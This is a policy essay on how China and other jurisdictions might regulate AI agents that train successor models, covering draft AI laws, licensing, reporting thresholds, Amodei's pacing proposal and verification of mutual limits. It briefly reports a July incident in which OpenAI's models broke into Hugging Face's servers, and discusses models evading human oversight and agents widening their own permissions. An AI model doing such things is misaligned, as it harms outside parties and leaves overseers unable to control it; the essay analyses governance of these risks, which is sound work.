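In mid-2023 the State Council announced that it would work towards drafting an AI law. DigiChina's *Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China's Artificial Intelligence Law* (2023) points out that such announcements can take a long time to lead to a law. Scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences drafted a personal information law in 2005 at the request of a government office, but the work then stalled for years. Little of their draft is visible in the law that took effect in 2021.

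By 2025, official interest in a single AI law seemed to have declined. In its annual work report, the legislature promised only more "legislative research" on AI and other new fields, according to Global Times' *Enhanced regulations set to propel China's AI boom in global race* (2025). Zhou Guangquan, a vice chairperson of the legislature's Constitution and Law Committee, told a Beijing forum that a comprehensive law was not immediately urgent. Zhou was also reluctant to borrow the risk-based approach of the European Union's AI Act, according to MLex's *China's legislature weighs AI regulation, cites need for research, gradual approach* (2025). A legal guide from Chambers also says that legislative work has moved away from a standalone law.

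Official language became firmer during 2026:

- On 12 March, Justice Minister He Rong promised to accelerate research on AI legislation, according to Xinhua's *Minister* (2026).
- The State Council put faster work on comprehensive AI legislation on its agenda for the year, as MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* reports. In May the justice ministry did the same, according to MLex's *China's justice ministry, top court step up AI legislative push* (2026).
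- On 31 July, Jiang Yi, a spokesperson for the state planning agency, said it would speed up "the legislative process of the AI Law" (钛媒体's *发改委：将加快人工智能法的立法进程* (2026) quotes the Chinese sentence).
- On 3 November, Wang Ruomeng, a deputy department head at the same agency, promised faster work on "basic and comprehensive" AI legislation.

Jiang named a particular law, while Wang's looser wording could describe one statute or several. Caixin reports that Wang also promised separate legislation on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses of AI, as well as safety standards and ethical norms for AI's whole life cycle. A life cycle normally includes training, so these standards and norms are the part of the promise most relevant to successor models. But they can be voluntary, and Wang did not say which of them would bind developers.

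Wang wanted developers and operators to disclose safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities, according to 凤凰网. Companies would get transition periods, guidance and regulatory sandboxes for their industries to make compliance easier. A disclosure duty could cover an internal run that went wrong, but the developer might have nothing to disclose about one that went as planned.

### What the scholars' drafts would cover

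Chinese legal scholars have written several complete drafts of an AI law, none of which has official status. The Academy of Social Sciences published its model law in August 2023, and a group from several universities followed with a proposal in March 2024. Nanjing University released a shorter "basic law" in April 2026, and Zhejiang University published a fourth text that September.

All four texts cover developers as well as companies that serve the public, so a company that kept its model private would still have some duties. In the Academy's draft, translated by DigiChina as *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023), the main regulatory tool applies to research and development as well as to the provision of AI. The 2024 proposal, translated by CSET as *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2024), makes developers, providers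 and users responsible for controlling ethical risks "in accordance with law". The Nanjing draft also gives developers their own duties, which AI Safety in China lists as Articles 29 to 36.

The drafts differ more on licences. The Academy proposed a "negative list" of AI activities that developers would need a government permit to develop or release. If successor training were on the list, the company, released and state-laboratory runs would all need permission before the agents started work. Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, writing for DigiChina, noted that the draft did not specify how officials would compile the list or how permits would relate to ethics review. Without clear answers, a developer could need two approvals for one project, or find that each regulator expected the other to handle it.

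The permit idea has lasted through successive versions of the model law. Version 2.0 combined the negative list with record-keeping, and its drafters included government advisers on AI legislation, according to MLex's *Chinese experts suggest negative list system be included in proposed AI law* (2024). *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.3.0* keeps licensing and registration based on the same list.

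The 2024 proposal gives special attention to "critical AI", according to the summary in AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China (Scholars' Draft)*. Systems in this class would face heavier duties, but the class is not a list of research activities that need a permit. A regulator could supervise a critical system closely without having the power to refuse permission to build it.

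The Nanjing draft bans some uses, such as large-scale unlawful surveillance, and defines a tier of high-risk activities. That tier includes systems that may trigger systemic risk through abilities such as automated decision-making. A group of agents training a successor could fit this description. AI Safety in China reports no licence requirement for the tier, and the 13-page draft leaves most details to later rules. Its lead author, Chen Kun, has proposed a separate statute on risk regulation, which would be a more natural place for a licence requirement.

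The drafts give little reason to expect a limit on military research. Articles 48 to 51 of the Nanjing text restrict how the state uses AI, but a military institute that is still training a model is not yet using it. The Academy's permit system is civilian. The ethics duty in the 2024 proposal is also civilian, as long as it depends on other laws that leave the military to regulate itself. A future AI law would probably leave military research to the Central Military Commission, as existing laws do.

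Zhejiang University's 99-article draft takes a different approach, which would matter for automated research if legislators adopted it. The draft grades an AI system's ability to act, the reliability of its judgement and the impact of its task, and an assessment would check whether the three match. 红星新闻's *浙大版人工智能法专家建议稿发布* (2026) reports four levels of autonomy, of which the highest is "autonomous execution". The assessment would cover research, testing, deployment, operation, updates and retirement, and developers would repeat it when a system or its task changed.

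Agents used to train a successor model would score high on autonomy, and each new model would require a new assessment. The impact of the task is harder to grade. The draft presumes a high impact for tasks involving areas such as life and health, major property, employment, the courts and public safety. The reported areas don't include AI research, so a regulator would have to argue that a badly controlled successor could threaten public safety.

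The second version, released on 7 November, adds rules on AI agents. *浙大发布《人工智能法》建议稿2.0版* (杨, 2026) reports that an agent could not widen its own permissions by reinterpreting its task or calling other tools, and that the person who assigned the task could pause it. These protections are useful to someone whose agent orders the wrong meal, which is the drafter Li Wenlong's example. But when agents train a successor model, the developer assigns the task. If it told them to build a better model and gave them the whole computing cluster, they could do almost anything on it without exceeding their permissions.

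### Four possible routes

An AI law is only one way to regulate successor training. The table compares it with three others.

| Route | Who would act | What would trigger the rule | Test runs it would reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| New entry on the re-examination list | MIIT and the Ministry of Science and Technology | A plan for a project that fits the entry | Company and state-laboratory runs; the released run unless a filing replaces the second review |
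| Licence under an AI law | The legislature, then the regulator it chooses | A plan for a listed activity | All three civilian runs; the military run only if legislators include it |
| Mandatory standard | TC260 as drafter, with the national standards authorities | Development of a system within the standard's scope | All three civilian runs, if the scope includes unreleased models |
| Reporting of large training runs | MIIT, the planning agency or the CAC | Use of more than a set amount of computing | All three civilian runs, if they are large enough |

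The list is the fastest route, because the two ministries can change it without waiting for the legislature. If they added successor training, developers would have to get an outside expert review before a successor run and register the project. Officials could check the register against what companies tell their investors. A company that had announced a self-training model but not registered the project would have to explain why. For unannounced projects, officials would depend mainly on complaints from employees.

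This route is weak mainly because developers decide for themselves whether the list covers a project, and the ethics measures have no penalties of their own. The ministries would also need to end the waiver for models that go through a public filing.

A licence would be stronger, because the state, not the developer's own committee, would decide whether the work could start, and the legislature could attach heavy fines or even criminal penalties. A ministry could not create such a system without a basis in higher law. The regulator would need experts to judge applications. It would also need the power to inspect clusters, because an unlicensed run looks the same from outside as any other heavy computing job. Severe penalties would at least give staff a reason to refuse to work on an unlicensed run, or to report it.

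The licence could take a long time to enact, as there is still no bill more than three years after the State Council's announcement. Legislators might move faster by adding a licence to an existing statute. Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reports that the Standing Committee amended 15 laws, including the Emergency Response Law, in a single decision on 6 November 2026. A short amendment covering a few kinds of AI research would be a much smaller task than a general AI law, though it would still need the leadership's support.

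A mandatory standard would control how developers carry out successor training. It could require complete logs or forbid the system that proposes a change from also judging the result. It could also make developers test how well a model does AI research before letting it work on the next one. In *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) recommend something similar for catastrophic risks generally. They want regulators to require tests for dangerous abilities throughout research and development, and to make each leading developer maintain a policy that commits it to specific safety measures if a model crosses a threshold.

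The numerical limits in China's 2025 standard for generative AI services mostly concern harmful content, which inspectors can count by taking samples. Zhang and colleagues therefore read too much into the limits when they treat them as evidence that regulators are willing to set standards based on capability. There is no agreed way to measure how close a model is to replacing a research team.

This lack of a measure is the standard's main weakness. Violations would also be hard to detect, because inspectors would have to enter the company and read and understand the run's logs.

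### Reporting large training runs

A reporting rule would address the problem shared by the other three, that officials may never hear of an internal run. Developers would have to tell a regulator when they planned to use more than a certain amount of computing power, but they would not need permission. The regulator could also ask how much of the work AI agents would do.

The legal basis for a rule on successor training is weak but may be sufficient. The CAC could cite Article 20 of the Cybersecurity Law, the article on AI. The law scholar Zou Xuegeng argues, in an essay translated in *Safeguarding the Sound Development of Artificial Intelligence Through Rule of Law* (Cowhig, 2026), that the law makes security part of the whole process of innovation. A State Council regulation would be safer, because Article 20 imposes no duty on developers and a ministry that relied on it might exceed its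 powers.

China is also building systems that could help officials check the reports. The five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 calls for more work on a national computing network and on state-backed platforms that send jobs to underused data centres. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China explains in DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) that the aim is to get more from scarce chips. But the platforms' records could also show who was running very large jobs, and officials could compare those records with developers' reports and with data on chip purchases and electricity.

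Many clusters would remain hard to see, because a developer with its own data centre would have to report itself, with no cloud company to report an unusually large job. Schaefer cites an estimate that China's cloud utilization rate is about 28 percent, compared with roughly 60 percent in the United States, partly because state enterprises and agencies have preferred to run their own machines.

The threshold would also need careful design. The draft export catalogue uses 10^26 computing operations as one of its tests for a large model. If a regulator adopted that figure, a developer with 10,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, would need about 290 days to reach it. A 30-day run would use about 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold, so the developer could train a new successor every month without reporting any of them.

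Regulators could fix this by adding together all the runs in one line of models. They would then have to decide when a new model belongs to an old line, which is hard if agents have changed its design and replaced its training data. Even a well-chosen threshold is based only on the size of the work, so a smaller run left entirely to agents might not be reportable, even though a huge run in which people made every decision would be.

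Reporting and the re-examination list would work better together than alone. Officials would learn from the reports which projects to ask about, and the list would give them grounds to require a review. Neither would cover a military institute working on its own network.

### An illustrative list entry

The wording of a new list entry would largely determine which projects it covered. The following text is an illustration and does not come from any Chinese document:

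> Research and development in which AI systems do most of the work of designing, training and testing a new AI model, whether or not the developer plans to release it. Human approval counts as part of the work only if the approver has examined the reasons for a step and is free to refuse it.

At a hypothetical company, agents propose 300 steps over six weeks, including changes to the training data, new model designs and the launch of each run. An engineer must approve every step, but sees a one-line summary, clicks "approve" within a few seconds and never refuses.

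An entry that covered only research "without human intervention" would miss this project, because a person intervened 300 times. The first sentence of the illustrative entry would probably cover it, but the company could argue that making decisions is the most important part of research and that its engineer made all of them. That argument fails under the second sentence because the engineer approved the steps without examining the reasons for them. The approvals therefore do not count, and the agents did most of the work.

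An expert panel would still need evidence, such as how long the engineer spent on each request, whether they opened the test results, and whether they could explain afterwards why one design was better than another. No single sign would be decisive. An engineer who approved all 300 proposals might have been careless, or the proposals might all have been sensible.

A harder case is an engineer who studies 30 of the 300 steps closely and approves the rest with little scrutiny. People arguably control the project if those 30 include every new training run, every change to the tests and every new permission for the agents, but not if they are all minor corrections to code. The ministries could deal with this by naming the kinds of step a person must always examine.

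The entry would also cover a student who used an automated program to design a tiny model for a class project. A minimum size would exclude the student, but it might also exclude small experiments that a company used to develop methods for a much larger run. A company could also register data preparation, training and testing as three separate projects, none of which fitted the entry. To prevent this, officials would have to treat linked projects as one, as they would for computing thresholds.

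### The Chinese debate over regulating research

Most Chinese legal scholars in the debate now favour some kind of AI law. The edited collection *人工智能法：必要性与可行性* (杨建军, 张凌寒, 周辉 and colleagues, 2024) calls this the mainstream academic view, but notes strong disagreement about the law's aims and contents, including when the state should step in.

*破解AI治理难题，立法该如何发力？* (2026), an article in 检察日报, the newspaper of China's prosecutors, presents AI regulation as a "Collingridge dilemma". Early in a technology's life it is easy to regulate, but its risks are hard to foresee. By the time the risks are clear, the technology has spread and is very hard to regulate. The article favours setting rules in advance over waiting for something to go wrong, but rejects a single law that tries to cover everything. Its examples are mostly about training data and harmful content, so it supports early rules in general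 more than a rule on automated research.

Zhang and colleagues apply the argument directly to research and development. They compare their proposals to fire-resistant building codes, which prevent fires, rather than fire escapes, which help people once a fire has started. The comparison suits successor training well, since a check at launch may come too late. But regulators know much less about which features of an automated run make it dangerous than engineers know about how buildings burn.

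王怡 (2026), in *可信任导向下人工智能立法的目的重构与规范展开*, argues more generally for a dedicated law, on the grounds that China's AI rules are scattered across many fields, which produces gaps in some places and duplicate regulation in others. Unreleased research is one such gap, though a new law would close it only if the drafters included the research stage.

*中國人工智能立法* (2026), an essay on the theory behind the Zhejiang draft, objects to demands for early, strict and comprehensive regulation. It attributes these demands to "risk anxiety" and argues that they treat very different systems, uses and stages of development alike. Sun Xiaoxia, who leads Zhejiang University's digital law institute, told 红星新闻 that AI's risks come from mismatches between a system and its task, not from how powerful the machine is.

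This is a fair objection to a rule that would put every research project through the same procedure. It is weaker against a narrow rule on successor training, because such training might involve the kind of mismatch Sun describes. Agents would have great freedom to act, their judgement would be hard to verify, and their mistakes could carry over into later models.

Other opponents want to gain experience before legislating. The legal scholars Zhi Zhenfeng and Dai Xin prefer to regulate particular industries first and move to a national law when conditions allow, according to China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026). Their priorities for the next three to five years include training data, liability and stronger legal backing for algorithm registration. They also want safety red lines that leave enough room for experiments. Two articles in state media in April 2026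 argued more bluntly that conditions for a unified law were "not ripe" and that its rules would be too rigid for such a fast-changing technology, AI Safety in China reports.

Caixin reports that companies also face duplicate compliance work and too many procedures before they can act. The Zhejiang draft tries to reduce both. A licence for successor training would add another step before training could start, on top of ethics review and any later filing.

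The five-year plan supports the case for waiting. It endorses "trigger-based regulation", in which regulators let innovation proceed and intervene quickly when a concrete risk appears, as the law professor Angela Huyue Zhang explains in DigiChina's forum on the plan. Zhang says tolerant regulation helped China's internet economy grow, but that the later swings towards strictness can frighten investors and entrepreneurs.

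Trigger-based regulation depends on regulators seeing the trigger, and the first visible sign of trouble in an internal successor training run might be a serious accident. A reporting duty would suit this approach better than a licence, because research could go ahead without approval and officials would know where to look for the first signs of danger.

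## Whether China's gap defeats the case for limits elsewhere

Opponents of AI limits in other countries often point to China. Applied to successor training, their argument has three steps:

- China's published rules do not limit successor training inside companies or the military.
- Chinese developers would therefore continue it.
- Limits on private developers elsewhere would therefore give China the lead, or push the work into state programmes.

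This competitiveness objection is weak against modest duties such as reporting but much stronger against a long halt that only one country observes. The text of Chinese law matters less than whether China would stop and whether anyone could verify that it had.

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 8 September 2026, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." He is quoted in Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a think tank report that favours talks with China on slowing down. Days later President Trump said that "whoever wins AI, wins", as Castillo and Chan (2026) report in *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*. In January 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, still thought that slowing down was impossible because autocracies would carry on regardless, according to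 Le Grand Continent's *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA (texte intégral)* (2026).

On the other side, the Institute for Law & AI calls the argument for racing China "misguided at every step". The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* criticizes the zero-sum assumption that whoever first reaches something like AGI wins.

### Similar gaps in Europe and California

China largely does not limit this research. A developer's own ethics committee can refuse a project, and the armed forces may have rules that outsiders cannot see. But no published Chinese rule caps the training of successor models, and Europe and California do not cap it either.

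The European Union's AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever operates them. It also excludes AI developed solely for scientific research, and most research, testing and development before a product reaches the market or enters service. The Act's duties for general-purpose models apply to models on the EU market. A recital leaves out models used for purely internal processes, as long as these are not essential to a product for others and do not affect people's rights. But a company planning a European release must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model's training will exceed 10^25 operations, even if the model is not yet on the market.

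California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, comes closer to regulating successor training. Its main duties fall on developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and earn over $500 million a year. They must publish a safety framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks from using their models internally, including the risk that a model evades human oversight. Their quarterly summaries to the state also cover these risks. But developers do not need permission to train a successor, and the maximum fine is $1 million per violation. The law's definition of catastrophic risk also excludes lawful activity by the federal government.

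| Jurisdiction | Before a company's successor run | During internal use of the successor | Military run |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Approval from the company's own ethics committee, if the work may pose ethical risks | Checks by the same committee, generally once a year | Military regulations, with no known limit |
| European Union | No duty unless the company plans a release | Mostly no duty | Exempt |
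| California | A published safety framework, but no permission | Risk summaries to the state | Outside the law in practice |

China requires approval for some projects before they start, which makes it stricter than California, but it is also looser because Chinese officials may never hear of an internal run.

American federal policy also focuses on the release of models. The Center for American Progress describes a secret, de facto licensing system under which the government kept two Anthropic models off the market for weeks and got OpenAI to agree to a controlled release of GPT-5.6. Illinois will require independent audits of frontier models, but not until January 2028.

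A Chinese opponent of limits could therefore make the same objection about the United States. A September post by the state broadcaster CCTV came close to making it, saying Washington must first prove that any rules are equally effective against American companies. The Center for American Progress is too generous in considering this condition mostly met already, because the federal framework is secret and no one in China can check what it requires.

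### What Chinese developers could do

The weakest part of the objection is the inference from what Chinese law allows to what Chinese developers will do. Besides legal permission, a developer needs to know how to automate the research, and it needs enough chips and a government willing to let it continue. As the Manus order showed, Chinese officials can act against a company without a rule written for AI. A Chinese ban would also be weak evidence of what developers do, since foreign governments would still have to find out whether laboratories obeyed it.

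Chinese developers are close behind American ones in capability. Castillo and Chan report that Chinese models are, by some measures, just as capable and often cheaper to use. But no Chinese developer has shown AI doing most of the work on a full-scale successor. Some of their progress may depend on American progress. White House officials accuse Chinese companies of distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. If the accusation is right, slower American progress would leave them less to copy.

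Computing is a bigger obstacle. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) compares the computing installed in the United States with everything available to Chinese firms. If Washington lets Chinese firms rent computing from American cloud companies, the American advantage peaks at seven times in 2027 and falls to three or five times by 2030, depending on how fast China expands its own chip production. If Washington strictly enforces its controls, the advantage reaches 12 times in 2027 and is between five and 17 times at the end of the decade.

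One estimate suggests a much wider gap, but it covers a single Chinese chipmaker, Huawei. The estimate, cited by Anthropic and reported by The Decoder, is that Huawei will reach 4 percent of Nvidia's total computing capacity in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Rhodium Group counts all the computing that Chinese firms can use, including chips they smuggle in or rent abroad.

Neither comparison rules out a Chinese successor run. National totals include chips that serve ordinary users, and a determined government could gather enough chips for one large project. The gap in chips makes it harder for many Chinese developers to run such projects at once, or to repeat them quickly. It is therefore reasonable to predict that China would continue, but the claim that it would do so at the American pace needs separate evidence.

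### Amodei's proposal and China's reply

By September 2026 Amodei had changed his mind about slowing down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he attributed the change to AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI and to the July incident in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Neither reason concerns China, so he seems to have become more worried about the danger without becoming more confident that China would stop.

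"Pacing", as Amodei uses the word, does not mean halting. Developers would keep training models, but slowly enough to make each one safe and for outside evaluators to confirm it. He thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. The plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

- Each leading developer gives independent evaluators the kind of access its employees have, including to training processes. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Anthropic committed to this step at once.
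- Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes coordination difficult.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible", while taking the difficulty of verification seriously.

The plan had support in the industry. Le Grand Continent notes that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk backed the essay. Fortune (2026) reported that in July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown, in case one became necessary.

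In the essay, Amodei also asked Washington to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, and to stop smuggling and remote access to foreign data centres. Most Chinese criticism focused on these requests. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) quotes the commerce ministry calling the essay "further proof" of an American pursuit of "technological hegemony in AI". *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) quotes foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun as saying that fearmongering and confrontation would only disrupt global AI governance.

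Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, pointed to a contradiction in Amodei's plan. Amodei accepts that pacing will eventually need China's cooperation, but wants to widen the American lead in the meantime. The criticism is fair, because a government is unlikely to agree to a slowdown designed to keep it behind. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University added that Anthropic competes with China's open-source models, which gives Amodei a commercial interest in restricting them.

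Xiao's record also shows that rejecting this plan does not mean rejecting all limits. MIRI notes that in April 2025 Xiao argued for trust and cooperation between the two countries to address AI's existential risks.

Observers disagree about how firm China's refusal is. In The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026), Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia says China is "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies. The researcher Gabriel Wagner sees more common ground between Amodei and the Chinese government than people assume, and points to Framework 3.0.

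In Leicht and Singer (2026), *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, Singer thinks the refusal reflects geopolitics and may change once Chinese companies see dangerous behaviour in their own models. The Center for American Progress adds that self-interest could also change China's position, since an AI that caused nationwide chaos could threaten the Communist Party's rule. Both arguments give plausible reasons why China might change its mind, but neither offers evidence that it has.

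### How much of the lead a limit would cost

A limit could end a country's lead only if it slowed developers enough for rivals to catch up. Suppose an American developer is 12 months ahead, the low end of the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic considers possible. If it works at half speed while its Chinese rival continues at full speed, the rival catches up after two years. If a rule slows the American developer by only 1 percent, the rival takes a century to catch up.

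Many proposed rules would add little burden. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* expects American safety advocates to ask next for outside audits and location checks for chips, and estimates that these would add a burden of about 1 percent. The estimate is informal, but even ten times that burden would take a decade to use up a 12-month lead in this example. The US government has accepted some burden of this kind by delaying American models while exempting Chinese open-weight ones.

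The calculation assumes steady progress, but successor training might make progress less steady. If each model speeds up development of the next, a short delay at the wrong moment could decide who leads. Rhodium Group treats this as the central disagreement about American chip controls. Anthropic and its allies think full automation could give the leader a decisive advantage, while Jensen Huang, the former head of Nvidia, sees it as another step in ordinary progress.

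On Huang's view, we would lose little from a temporary limit. We could lose a lot from delay if the advantage would be decisive, but the leader would then also be running the most dangerous experiment with the least time to notice a mistake, and winning is worth much less if the winner cannot control the result.

The Institute for Law & AI argues that a close race makes cooperation more sensible, because a truce could help both powers get transformative AI at around the same time. That follows if each side fears losing more than it values winning. But a close race also makes cheating more rewarding, since a few months of secret work could put the cheater ahead. So the argument supports a truce only if each side has a good chance of catching the other cheating.

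For people who expect a decisive advantage, chip controls are an alternative to a truce because they would slow China without its agreement while American developers slowed voluntarily. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the US Senate for Anthropic, called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor in whether China closes the gap. Huang and others reply that tighter controls would speed up China's efforts to make its own chips. Controls could also make a mutual agreement harder to reach, though Washington might offer to relax them in return for inspections.

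### Work that moves into state programmes

If a limit binds only private developers, a government could continue the same research in a defence programme. The EU AI Act's defence exemption would allow this, and SB 53 could not prevent it.

Companies and security agencies already work closely together in the United States. The Council on Foreign Relations cites reports that Anthropic placed about half a dozen engineers with the National Security Agency to conduct offensive cyber operations. If the training of successor models moved into such a programme, it would receive less public scrutiny and probably no independent evaluation.

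The government would probably still need the companies' staff and data centres. A limit on the activity itself, including work done under government contracts, would therefore apply to much of a state programme. Such a limit would be harder to achieve politically than legally, because a legislature that expected China's military to continue the work would be reluctant to restrain its own military.

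This part of the objection applies only to limits that cover just private companies. It also does not show that limits would cause the move to government control, since a government that saw successor training as a military asset might take it over anyway.

### Guardrails between the governments

China and the United States have begun talking about AI risks, but they have not agreed to limit any research. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that officials held a first AI dialogue in September 2026, even as Trump publicly rejected guardrails. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that that month's summit produced a channel for AI incidents and, according to the White House, an agreement to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

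The US and Chinese leaders agreed only on "minimum guardrails" in Shenzhen in November, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump said they had discussed superintelligence without specifically defining it. Without a definition, nobody can tell which research a guardrail would cover. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump also warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi repeated his call for human control. Days before the summit, the US Commerce Department had closed a loophole that let Chinese developers rent American computing in overseas data centres.

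CCTV's other condition for talks, that the two sides separate genuine security threats from technological competition, would be especially hard to apply to successor training because the same run could produce both a commercial advantage and a model that nobody can control. The Center for American Progress suggests starting with a narrow definition of a security threat and widening it over time. An attack on outside servers would easily fit a narrow definition, but the two sides would probably still disagree about whether a successful internal run was a threat.

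The Institute for Progress (IFP) proposes a more direct agenda, in which Washington would use the dialogue to write joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare ways to verify them. Neither government has announced such work.

### Conditional limits and what inspectors could verify

Most people who want a pause already make it conditional on China. The campaign group Pause AI, quoted in Astral Codex Ten, asks for an international pause under a treaty that China would also have to sign. In November, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable" and proposed legal speed limits to prevent fully automated self-improvement (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) reports that in December he said he would support a pause only as part of a verifiable global freeze that includes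 China.

Bessent's remark does not apply to a proposal of this kind, because the pause would not start unless China joined. The objection would then have to rest on a prediction that China would refuse or cheat.

A country could also adopt a limit that expires. Congress might, for example, restrict automated successor training for a year and renew the restriction only if China had accepted a similar one. This would cap the possible loss. But evidence of Chinese cheating might arrive late or stay classified, and developers who disliked the limit would have a strong incentive to exaggerate that evidence.

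Any mutual limit depends on verification, and Singer describes the science of verification as "nascent". Inspectors could most easily check physical things, especially advanced chips, which come from a small number of factories. If each country declared its chips, inspectors could compare the declarations with production and sales records, then visit data centres to count the chips.

An incomplete count of chips would still help. At the chip speed assumed in the discussion of reporting thresholds, a hidden cluster of 1,000 chips would need almost eight years to perform 10^26 operations, ten times as long as the 10,000 chips in that example. Inspectors would have to find most chips, but not all of them. Smuggling makes this harder, and so would a large Chinese chip industry whose production figures outsiders could not confirm.

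Counting chips would not show whether agents were building a successor, so inspectors would also need to see logs and talk to staff. Evaluators embedded in a company, as in Amodei's plan, would have that access. In principle, China and the United States could let evaluators acceptable to both work at their largest developers. Both governments would worry about espionage, since an evaluator who understood a training run well enough to judge it could also learn to copy it.

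Military institutes are the hardest case. Neither country is likely to let the other's inspectors examine a secret programme's logs. Both countries might accept limits on the number of undeclared chips and rely on their intelligence services to look for large hidden clusters. These measures could restrict the scale at which either country secretly trains successor models, but would probably miss small experiments that improve the methods for a later training run.

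### Versions of the objection that survive

China's lack of a rule does not justify inaction elsewhere. Europe and the United States have similar gaps, and a missing law is poor evidence of what Chinese developers can do or what their government will allow. The gap is also no reason to avoid reporting duties, audits or safety tests that would reduce the American lead only slightly. These rules would be useful even if China never copied them, because an American developer can lose control of a successor model whatever happens in China.

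The gap in China's rules is a strong objection to a long, unconditional halt in the leading country. China has publicly rejected a slowdown on American terms, its developers are close behind, and no one could currently verify that they had stopped. Supporters of such a halt would have to argue that continuing is more dangerous than losing the lead. Some believe this, but they cannot also claim that a halt would have no downside.

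If both countries agreed to a limit, the main remaining objection would be that either could break it in secret. A limit on the largest civilian training runs might become verifiable if both governments accepted inspections. A complete ban on training successor systems, covering small experiments and military laboratories, would depend on trust that the two countries do not have.
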